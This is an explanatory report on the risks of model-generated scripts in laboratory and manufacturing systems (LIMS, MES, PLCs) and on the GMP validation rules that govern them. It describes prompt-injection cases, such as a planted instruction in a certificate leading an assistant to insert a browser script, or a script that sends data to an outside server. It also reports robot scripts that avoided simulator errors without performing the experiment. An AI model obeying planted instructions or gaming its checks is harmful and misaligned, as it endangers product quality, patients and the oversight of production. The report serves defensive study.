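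## How an unchecked script could reach laboratory and manufacturing systems

Laboratories and factories also keep data in databases, display it on web pages and automate routine work with scripts, so the flaws described so far can occur there. The consequences can be more serious because staff rely on the data to decide whether a batch of medicine is fit for sale, and machines take their settings from it.

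### What a LIMS and an MES do

A laboratory information management system (LIMS) records samples, tests and results. At a factory that makes vitamin C tablets, for example, the LIMS numbers the sample from each new batch and lists the tests it needs. An analyst measures the vitamin C and enters the result, and the LIMS compares it with the specification, the range in which the result must fall. If the batch passes every test, a quality manager can release it for sale.

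A manufacturing execution system (MES) directs and records production on the factory floor. It stores the recipe, shows operators each step and sends settings to machines. It also compiles the batch record, which lists who did what to a batch and when.

| Data | Usual system | Example | Possible effect of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | LIMS | 99.2% of the vitamin C stated on the label | A bad batch passes or a good one fails |
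| Specification | LIMS | 95.0 to 105.0% | Later batches pass or fail wrongly |
| Recipe | MES | Mix for 12 minutes | Machines make later batches wrongly |
| Batch record | MES | An operator weighed 50.0 kg at 09:14 | Staff can't trace a fault to its cause |

A laboratory information management system (LIMS) and a manufacturing execution system (MES) exchange data with each other and with other software and equipment. An instrument usually has its own software that sends results to the LIMS as a file or over a direct connection. The MES may hold a batch until the LIMS reports that the batch has passed. Business software sends production orders to the MES and receives stock figures from it. The MES also sends recipe settings towards the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that open valves and run motors.

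Engineers often describe these layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them upwards from the machinery. The version in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) puts sensors and valves at Level 0, PLCs at Level 1, operators' control screens at Level 2, the MES at Level 3 and business networks at Levels 4 and 5. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The model does not include the LIMS, which often runs on an office network.

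A script can affect a machine without connecting to it directly. If a script changes the mixing time in a manufacturing execution system (MES) database from 12 minutes to 2, the MES may send the new time to the mixer as an ordinary setting.

### Four routes for a generated script

Model output could reach these systems in at least four ways.

| Model output | Sink | Rights needed | Barrier that should stop it |
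|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst's script for processing results | The LIMS database | Permission to write results | A read-only account, with results entering only through the LIMS |
| A query from an assistant that answers questions | The database engine | The rights of the assistant's account | A read-only role limited to the necessary tables |
| A report or comment on a LIMS or MES page | A colleague's browser | Permission to save the text | Encoding or sanitising at display |
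| A program for a robot or controller | The robot's software or the PLC | Permission to load programs | Simulation, a trial run and safety limits outside the program |

Analysts write data-processing scripts because instruments often export results in awkward formats. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics*, count coding help among the most common practical uses of language models in their field. Typical scripts filter tables of genes or combine results with descriptions of the samples. Analysts who enter results need write access, so a script run under their accounts has it too.

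A read-only database role suits an assistant that answers questions about laboratory or manufacturing records, but it doesn't make the answers correct. If a quality manager asks which batches failed in May, a query that leaves out repeat tests could miss a batch that passed its first test but failed its second.

The web pages of a LIMS or MES can have the same cross-site scripting flaws as a chat page. For example, an assistant might save its summary of a supplier's certificate as a comment on a delivery. If an instruction planted in the certificate makes the assistant include a script in the comment, the script could run in the browser of the quality manager, who is allowed to release batches. Asking for the manager's password again before each release would stop the script from releasing a batch.

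An engineer might ask a model to write code for a programmable logic controller that closes a valve when a tank is full. The code has no effect until someone loads it onto the controller, usually from a computer with access to the control network. The company can therefore require a review and a trial with water first. An overflow pipe or an independent safety controller protects the tank even if the code is wrong.

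### A batch at 94.6% passes

The tablet factory's specification for vitamin C is 95.0 to 105.0% of the amount on the label. An analyst asks a model for a script that rounds the results to whole numbers for a report and marks each batch as passed or failed. For a batch at 94.6%, the relevant lines do this:

```python
result = round(94.6)
passed = 95.0 <= result <= 105.0
```

Python rounds 94.6 to 95, which is within the range, so `passed` is true even though the batch should have failed. The script carries out both requests, but in the wrong order. It should compare the measured value with the limits before rounding it.

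| Measured | Rounded | Script | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.4% | 94% | Fail | Fail |
| 94.6% | 95% | Pass | Fail |
| 99.2% | 99% | Pass | Pass |
| 105.4% | 105% | Pass | Fail |
| 105.6% | 106% | Fail | Fail |

For results with one decimal place, the script has widened the range to 94.6–105.4%. If most batches are close to 100%, it could mark every batch correctly for months. Ang and colleagues warn that the syntax of generated code may not reveal its limitations, and they recommend testing it on representative data. A representative month may contain no result near a limit, so the analyst should also test invented results just inside and just outside each limit.

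The mistake has worse consequences if the script also saves its results in the LIMS. The LIMS compares the saved value of 95 with the specification and passes the batch too, so the second check misses the error. The LIMS then reports the pass to the MES, which lifts its hold on the batch. The instrument's software still has the original 94.6, but somebody would have to compare the two records to notice the difference. It would be safer for the script to submit the unrounded value and let the LIMS decide whether the batch passes.

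Mantle, Rammohan and colleagues (2019), in *Cyberbiosecurity for Biopharmaceutical Products*, are more optimistic about established plants that make protein medicines in large batches. They find it hard to imagine interference with production going undetected there, given the plants' quality controls and restricted access. They worry more about cell and gene therapies, whose small batches provide little past data for comparison. Their argument depends on sound testing, but in the tablet example the faulty script is part of the test.

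### How a direct database write bypasses the audit trail

A laboratory information management system (LIMS) normally keeps an audit trail, an automatic record of who changed which data, when, and what the previous value was. When an analyst corrects a result on the screen, the LIMS checks the analyst's permissions, requires a reason, saves the new value and adds an entry to the trail. The LIMS's own code usually performs all of these steps.

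A script with a database password can skip that code:

`UPDATE results SET value = 95 WHERE sample_id = 4107`

The database checks only whether the account has permission to change the table. It saves the new value without requiring a reason, and the LIMS adds nothing to its audit trail because the change bypassed it. The screen now shows 95, while the last entry in the trail still shows 94.6. A careful reviewer could notice the mismatch, but if the script had entered the original result, there would be no earlier value to compare it with.

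Some systems avoid this gap with database triggers, small programs that the database runs whenever a table changes. A trigger records the change even if the LIMS is not involved. But the database may have a record of only the account that made the change, and if the script uses the LIMS's own account, the entry won't identify the person who ran it. An account with administrator rights can also switch the trigger off.

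The simplest remedy is to give scripts no direct write access. They can instead submit results through the LIMS's programming interface, which can apply the same checks and add the same audit entry as the screen does. CISA recommends that logs identify an AI system separately from people and other machines. A generated script could likewise have its own account, and the log could also record who started it.

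Regulated companies must keep audit trails by law, but an unreliable record also causes practical harm. Mantle and colleagues give the example of a master cell bank, the frozen stock from which a company grows the cells that produce a medicine. If an intruder corrupts the record of its storage conditions, the company can no longer be sure that the cells are usable, even if they are unharmed. A script that overwrites the recorded temperatures by mistake would create the same doubt.

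### A model-written script in a regulated company

Companies that make medicines already use generated code for routine work. Kong describes one case in *Applying Large Language Models (LLMs) in GMP Regulated Biotech IT Compliance*, a post on the blog of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE). ISPE notes that such posts are the writers' own views. GMP, or good manufacturing practice, is the set of rules for producing medicines to a consistent quality.

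Kong, an IT compliance engineer, regularly checks whether users of laboratory instrument software have only the permissions the company approved. A manual check took between half an hour and nearly a day, and a second person had to review it.

Kong first uploaded sample lists to general chatbots, but the chatbots mixed up users with similar names, and the uploads risked leaking confidential information. Kong then asked for a Python script, but a short request produced code that relied on guesses about how the files were arranged and failed on inconsistent headings. In a later prompt, Kong specified the exact columns and asked for four steps, with a saved worksheet after each. The worksheets helped Kong find mistakes such as wrong columns and incomplete data, and a check now takes about a minute.

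The script is a fairly safe use of generated code because it reads exported copies and cannot change anyone's permissions. However, if it skipped a row in the list of current users, and that row belonged to an account nobody had approved, it would give no warning. Kong describes debugging the code but not formally validating it, and does not mention whether a second person still reviews the result.

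Kong hopes to connect the script directly to the laboratory software and run it on a schedule without supervision. The long-term aim is to synchronise actual and approved permissions in real time. If this means correcting permissions as well as reporting differences, the script will need write access to user accounts. A skipped row could then lock an analyst out of the software.

### Generated scripts for laboratory robots

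Researchers were testing whether language models could program robots soon after GPT-4 appeared. In *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation*, Inagaki, Kato and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for Python scripts for the OT-2, a robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between containers. The scripts were meant to make the robot replace the liquid in which cells grow. They ran each script in a simulator and returned any error message to the model, for up to five attempts.

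Some prompts listed every step. When a prompt gave only the goal and general information about the equipment, GPT-4 chose suitable liquids and volumes itself.

| Prompt | Model | Success on first attempt | Success within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Every step | GPT-4 | 13 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| Goal only | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
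| Goal only | GPT-4 | 3 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

Some of GPT-4's failures occurred because OpenAI's service was busy. But a success meant only that the simulator reported no error. When the researchers tried a longer procedure, a test of how many cells survive a treatment, the script again ran without errors. They read the script and found that it avoided the errors without carrying out the experiment. This could happen because the feedback loop favored scripts that produced no error messages, and a script that does very little produces few.

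Models have improved greatly since 2023, and newer systems check more before a robot moves. *PRISM* (2026) uses several language-model agents to plan and criticise an experiment, then translate it into instructions for a liquid handler, a robot arm and machines that seal and unseal plates. The protocol first runs in a digital twin, a simulation of the laboratory that can detect physical errors and steps in the wrong order. Such a simulation could show the arm about to hit a plate, but it would be less likely to reveal a wrong concentration, because the robot makes the same movements whatever is in the bottle.

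In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) combine automatic validation and error correction with a diagram of the protocol, which a scientist can edit directly or ask an agent to change. The diagram should make review easier for biologists who don't program, since a missing washing step is probably easier to see there than in two hundred lines of Python.

*WetRobo* (2026) describes a kit for biological laboratories in which coding agents write the robot's program and revise it as they observe the results. The kit includes instructions for the agent, recorded demonstrations and a list of compatible hardware. Each session produces the final program and a record of the robot's actions. Researchers can use this record to find out why an experiment failed, but the samples may already be lost.

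OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave the model much less freedom. Their aim was to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, explain that GPT-5 filled in a structured file instead of writing robot code. Each file described the mixtures for one plate with 384 small wells:

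1. GPT-5 proposed the mixtures.
2. A program compared the file with rules on the plate's layout, the control samples, the number of repeats and the permitted volumes.
3. Ordinary software converted the accepted file into instructions for the robots.
4. The robots ran the experiment, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

After six rounds, the protein cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published result. The scale of the work is less certain, because Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 on 580 plates.

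From the fourth round, GPT-5 could also search the web, so it might have read a page with a planted instruction. If the model could control the robots only through the file, such an instruction could have wasted a plate or spoiled a result, but it could not have made the robots exceed the permitted volumes. GPT-5 also suggested new ingredients, but it could use them only after the researchers bought them and added them to the list.

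The rules checked whether the robots could carry out an experiment, but an experiment that passed could still produce poor data. In the first round, GPT-5's notes included criticism of large differences between repeats of the same mixture. The researchers changed several stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the differences shrank. OpenAI acknowledges that people were still needed to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients.

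### Attacks on factory software

Attackers already exploit flaws in manufacturing software. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added three flaws in DELMIA Apriso, a manufacturing execution system from Dassault Systèmes, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Factories often connect Apriso to their business planning software, according to Field Effect's *CISA warns of exploited flaw in DELMIA Apriso manufacturing software* (2025).

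| Flaw | Type | Date added |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5086 | Unsafe deserialisation | 11 September 2025 |
| CVE-2025-6204 | Code injection | 28 October 2025 |
| CVE-2025-6205 | Missing authorisation | 28 October 2025 |

NVD's *CVE-2025-6204 Detail* states that the code injection flaw could let an attacker run any code and affects DELMIA Apriso releases from 2020 to 2025. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Dassault Systèmes DELMIA Apriso flaws* reports that an attacker could use the missing authorisation flaw to gain privileged access to the application. NVD's *CVE-2025-5086* links to a technical report of attempted attacks using the deserialisation flaw.

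These flaws were all in Apriso's own code and didn't involve model output. The listings are evidence that attackers can reach some of these systems and want to, but they don't identify the attackers or show whether anyone altered a recipe or a batch record.

A language model could make such flaws easier to reach in a factory that keeps its MES off the internet. As in the TicketOracle experiment, an assistant on the internal network might pass on an attacker's request. If the MES didn't check authorisation, it would accept the request without a login.

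Unchecked model output could plausibly pass through a LIMS or MES and lead to a wrongly released product or a misdirected machine, but no such incident is documented. Neither the Apriso notices nor the laboratory studies above describe one. It is well established that models write faulty code and that people run scripts with wide permissions. Companies have little reason to publicise production mistakes, and an investigator who finds a faulty script may not ask whether a model wrote it, so it is hard to estimate how often such incidents happen, if they happen at all.

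### Official advice on AI near machinery

CISA wrote its guidance with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and published it on 3 December 2025. The guidance is voluntary and meant for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of its advice would suit any factory.

According to the guidance, companies typically use language models at the business levels of the Purdue model, where the models may work on data exported from the factory. Closer to the machines, companies typically use predictive models that learn from sensor data, for example to forecast when a motor will need repair. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information.

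CISA recommends that the factory's network push data out to an AI system, so that the AI system has no permanent connection into the network. In the tablet factory, the MES could send a copy of the day's production data to an assistant on the office network. A planted instruction might still falsify the assistant's answer, but the assistant would have no connection it could use to change a recipe. Somebody would have to enter any useful suggestion by hand, which takes time and can introduce typing errors.

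The agencies also want people to take part in important decisions, because a system that controls equipment directly can cause problems faster than operators notice them. Companies should first test AI systems away from live production, eventually with real hardware, and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. These precautions would also be sensible for a generated PLC program.

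Aghaee and Shaker (2026) reviewed 118 publications in *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems* and reached a similar conclusion. They consider language models most credible for interpreting data, diagnosing faults and supporting engineers, and least mature for helping to control a running machine. Basic control needs exact timing and mathematical guarantees that a language model can't provide.

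Generated PLC code is hard to place in this ranking. The model only supports an engineer and is no longer involved once the program is on the controller, so a slow or inconsistent model can't disturb the machine. But if the program contains a mistake, the controller repeats it every time the same conditions occur. The risk depends more on review and testing before someone loads the program than on how far the model was from the machine.

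Researchers are also trying to make such code safer as the model writes it. *SafeCodeRL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which separate agents plan, write, inspect and test software for sensors and the gateways that connect them to networks. The system blocks some dangerous code before it runs anywhere, including in a sandbox. On standard benchmarks, it reduced high-risk vulnerabilities by more than 60%. The tests used simulated sensor data and no physical devices, so they can't show how the code would behave with a sticking valve or a failing sensor.

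In its guidance, CISA asks operators to keep an inventory of AI components and to log their inputs and outputs. A script that an engineer got from a chatbot contains no AI, so it could easily be missing from that inventory. To include it, the company would have to record the script's origin when someone first installs it.

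## What validation rules demand of a generated script in regulated production

Medicine makers have to keep an inventory of the software that matters to their products and show that it works. In the European Union, these duties come from the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of its manufacturing guidelines that covers computer systems. The duties apply whether a person or a language model wrote the code.

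### Documented evidence that software works

In medicine manufacturing, software is validated when the company has documented evidence that it does what it is meant to do. Staff write down the requirements, test the software against each one, keep the results and approve them before anyone relies on the software. (The industry calls the written steps of such a test a "test script", which is not a program.)

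Suppose the tablet factory tries to validate the analyst's script from the previous section, which rounded a vitamin C result of 94.6% to 95% and passed a batch that should have failed. One requirement would be that the script fails every batch below 95.0% or above 105.0%. A tester enters 94.9, 95.0, 105.0 and 105.1. The script passes all four, so the tester rejects it because 94.9 and 105.1 should have failed.

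The opinion article *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes validation as a claim about continuity. Earlier test results count only if the software is still close enough to what the company tested. A saved script meets this condition fairly easily because the file stays the same until somebody edits it, although an update to one of its libraries can still change what it does. It is much harder to show this for the model that wrote the script, because the model can answer the same question differently each time and its vendor can alter it without the customer noticing. If an analyst asks for the script again, even with the same prompt, the model may produce a different program that the old tests don't cover.

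### Why input validation is something else

Security engineers use "validation" for checking a text before a program acts on it. A script can pass that check and fail the manufacturing kind, or the other way round. Here are two versions of the tablet script, each with one fault:

| Version | File with a hostile sample label | Batch at 94.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every value and label, but rounds too early | Rejects the file | Passes the batch wrongly |
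| Calculates correctly, but pastes the label into a database command | May run part of the label as a command | Fails the batch correctly |

The second version could pass many tests if they all used ordinary labels. Testers would find its fault only if the requirements included safe handling of unusual labels.

A proposed revision of the EU rules makes this more likely. EU inspectors worked on the July 2025 draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicine inspectorates. The draft includes security among the requirements that a company should write down, and it calls for more testing at the limits and with wrong input. It separately requires a check that typed-in data are plausible, but that check wouldn't have saved the tablet batch, because 94.6% is a plausible result.

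### Evidence, access, records and approval

The main American rule on electronic records is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11). It requires companies to validate the systems that hold these records, limit access to authorised people, and keep a secure audit trail. In the ISPE post, Kong, the compliance engineer whose script compares user permissions, lists Part 11 among the strict requirements on access to laboratory software.

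Under the European Commission's text, validation should include a check that data keep their value and meaning when they move to another system. A script that saves 94.6 as 95 fails this check. Tests should also cover data limits and error handling, and the company should take reasonable steps to ensure that software was developed under a proper quality system. A script from a chatbot has no record of such development, so the company has to do that work itself, starting with the requirements.

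Part 11 requires an audit trail for the electronic records it covers, while the 2011 Annex 11 says companies should consider building one in, based on a risk assessment. Annex 11 also says they should document the reason for any change to important data. A script that writes straight into the LIMS database may record neither that reason nor the user's name. The PIC/S draft is stricter about names and treats any shared account that can change data as a violation of data integrity. If three analysts ran the tablet script under one account with write access, the company would have trouble defending this.

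Under 21 CFR 211.22, an American medicine maker needs a quality unit with the authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and finished batches. A script that marks batches as passed applies a specification, so it would be prudent to have the quality unit approve the script too. In the EU, only a Qualified Person, a named expert with legal responsibility for the batch, may certify its release. The tablet script therefore can't release a batch there, but it can give the Qualified Person a wrong number.

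### The Purolea warning letter

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the quality unit's duty to AI-written documents in a warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). Purolea, a maker of homeopathic medicines in Michigan, had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records (the instructions for making each product). The FDA found that the company had violated section 211.22(c) by failing to review these documents for accuracy and compliance.

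Purolea had also sold its products without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a good product. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. Coding assistants similarly leave out anti-forgery tokens.

Purolea had stopped production by the time of the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, the FDA requires an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

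The letter concerned generated documents, not executed code. Under OWASP's categories, this is overreliance rather than improper output handling, and the FDA also uses the word "overreliance". The phrase "any output" is broad enough to include a script, but applying it to one is an inference. AI was only one of the company's problems. The inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and Purolea had released medicines without testing them for microbes.

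*FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (NutraIngredients, 2026) counts the letter to Purolea as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, Eglovitch (2026) reports an attorney's view that the FDA's action doesn't mean the agency opposes AI. The letter supports this view, since it allows Purolea to keep using AI under review.

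### Europe's draft rule on generative models

In July 2025, European regulators published a draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22*, on artificial intelligence. According to the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these applications, it allows only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. In non-critical applications, a company may use a language model if a qualified person is responsible for ensuring that its output is suitable.

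The draft would clearly stop a language model from deciding whether a vitamin C batch passes. It would probably also rule out an assistant that writes and runs a new script for every batch, because the model is then part of the process. A saved script is ordinary programmed code and falls under Annex 11. The draft doesn't settle whether asking a model to write that script counts as a critical use. A sensible reading is that the model may help write the script as long as a qualified person takes responsibility for the code and the company validates it before use.

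These rules are still a draft. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) received about 1,300 comments on it, and industry associations asked the agency to allow language models in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) describes a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to examine guardrails, the technical checks around a model. One question for the experts was whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that EMA may relax the ban, but admits that he is inferring this from how institutions behave and that the agency has not said so.

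In February 2026, the agency expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The 2011 version of Annex 11 stays in force until its revision takes effect, as the software vendor Scilife notes.

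### When a person checks each result

The Annex 22 draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company then has to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process, and may need to check every output.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online where such checking failed. A client used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from the normal process. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one packaging site had never received a high rating. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, and it gave low or medium ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing. Some of the packaging deviations should have been rated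 high.

The tablet script could get past reviewers in the same way, because a saved result of 95% looks normal on its own.

Drapeau proposes testing the reviewers. A company would qualify a specific person to use a specific version of a system for one task, and test whether that person catches known kinds of error under realistic time pressure. For generated scripts, the test could include a program that rounds values before comparing them. This seems more informative than a certificate from a general AI course, although a reviewer who catches the planted errors may still miss a new one.

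### ISPE's seven control layers

*Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making* (Bechmann and Albrechtsen, 2026), an article in ISPE's magazine, proposes seven layers of controls for companies that want language models to make some manufacturing decisions, such as sorting complaints. Each layer is meant to make up for weaknesses in the others.

The validation rules don't cover generated code, so the last two columns of this table are an inference. The faulty script rounds too early. The hostile script has an extra line that sends data to an outside server, which the model added because of an instruction planted in a file it read.

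| Layer | What it does | Faulty script | Hostile script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input guardrails | Check requests and data before the model receives them | Unlikely to help, since the request is normal | May catch the planted instruction |
| 2. Domain knowledge | Gives the model approved specifications and procedures | Helps if a procedure covers rounding | Little help |
| 3. Model selection | Favours a capable model that resists attacks | Makes the mistake less likely | Makes obedience less likely |
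| 4. Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on approved examples | Makes the mistake less likely | Little help |
| 5. Output guardrails | Check the output before anyone uses it | Catch it if they test values near the limits | Catch it if they look for outside connections |
| 6. Monitoring | Compares a sample of results with human work | Catches it eventually | May miss it, since the results are correct |
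| 7. Explainability and transparency | Record each step and help explain the output | Help investigators afterwards | Help investigators afterwards |

The fifth layer is the most useful for scripts because it can examine the program just before it runs. One suggested guardrail compares the answers of several identical models, but if they all round too early, they will all give the same wrong result. Another uses a second model as a judge. Bechmann and Albrechtsen accept this check only as a supplement, warning that two language models can share the same weaknesses. Running the script with a result of 94.6% would take less computation and be more reliable than either guardrail.

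None of the seven layers limits what a script can reach once it is running, so the company still needs a sandbox and a restricted database account.

### How much validation a small script needs

Full validation can look absurd to an analyst with a ten-minute script. Suppose the script saves five minutes a week, or a little over four hours a year. If the requirements, risk assessment, test plan, report and signatures take three working days, the company needs more than five years to recover the time. The analyst may go back to copying figures by hand, which causes mistakes too, or may run the script without telling anyone. Language models worsen the problem by making new scripts so easy to get.

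Industry associations made a related complaint at the February meeting with the EMA. They asked for proportionate rules that separate high-risk from low-risk uses of AI and take account of smaller companies. The regulators took no position on these requests, but they agreed that administrative burden shouldn't hinder responsible innovation.

Validation rules allow the effort to vary with risk. The European Commission's 2011 text bases the extent of validation on a documented risk assessment, and the proposed revision keeps that principle. The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, finalised in September 2025, takes a similar approach. Under it, the manufacturer identifies what the software is for, judges whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety, chooses tests to match and keeps a suitable record. Low-risk functions may need only informal testing. The guidance is for makers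 of medical devices, so a tablet factory can use the method but can't treat the guidance as a rule for medicines.

*Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the existing American and European rules as flexible enough for AI. The consultancy EY argues that good manufacturing practice requires traceability, change control and validation for the intended use, but not identical output every time. Both firms advise companies that want to use AI, so they have an interest in these conclusions, but the wording of Annex 11 supports them on proportionality.

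No regulator prescribes the levels in this table, which shows one way a company might apply the principle:

| Generated script | Likely worst result | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a chart for a training talk from exported data | A misleading slide | The analyst compares a few points with the data |
| Compares laboratory accounts with the approved list | An unapproved account stays open | Written requirements, tests with missing rows and similar names, and a second reviewer |
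| Marks batches as passed and saves the results in the LIMS | A bad batch reaches patients | Full validation, including values near the limits and hostile labels, with approval by the quality unit |

The risk assessment is the weak point because the person who wants to use the script may also describe its purpose, and that purpose can change. A chart made for a training talk may be used six months later in deciding whether to release a batch. Annex 11 calls for periodic evaluation of computer systems, but nobody will evaluate a script that was never added to the inventory.

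Changing what the script can do often takes less work than arguing about how much to test it. The PIC/S draft recommends reducing risk through the design of the process or system where possible. If the tablet script only draws the report, and the LIMS gets the unrounded result directly from the instrument, a rounding mistake in the script can't cause a failing batch to pass. The company can then justify much lighter validation. For a weekly job, it can validate one script with a few adjustable settings and reuse it instead of asking a model for a new one each time.
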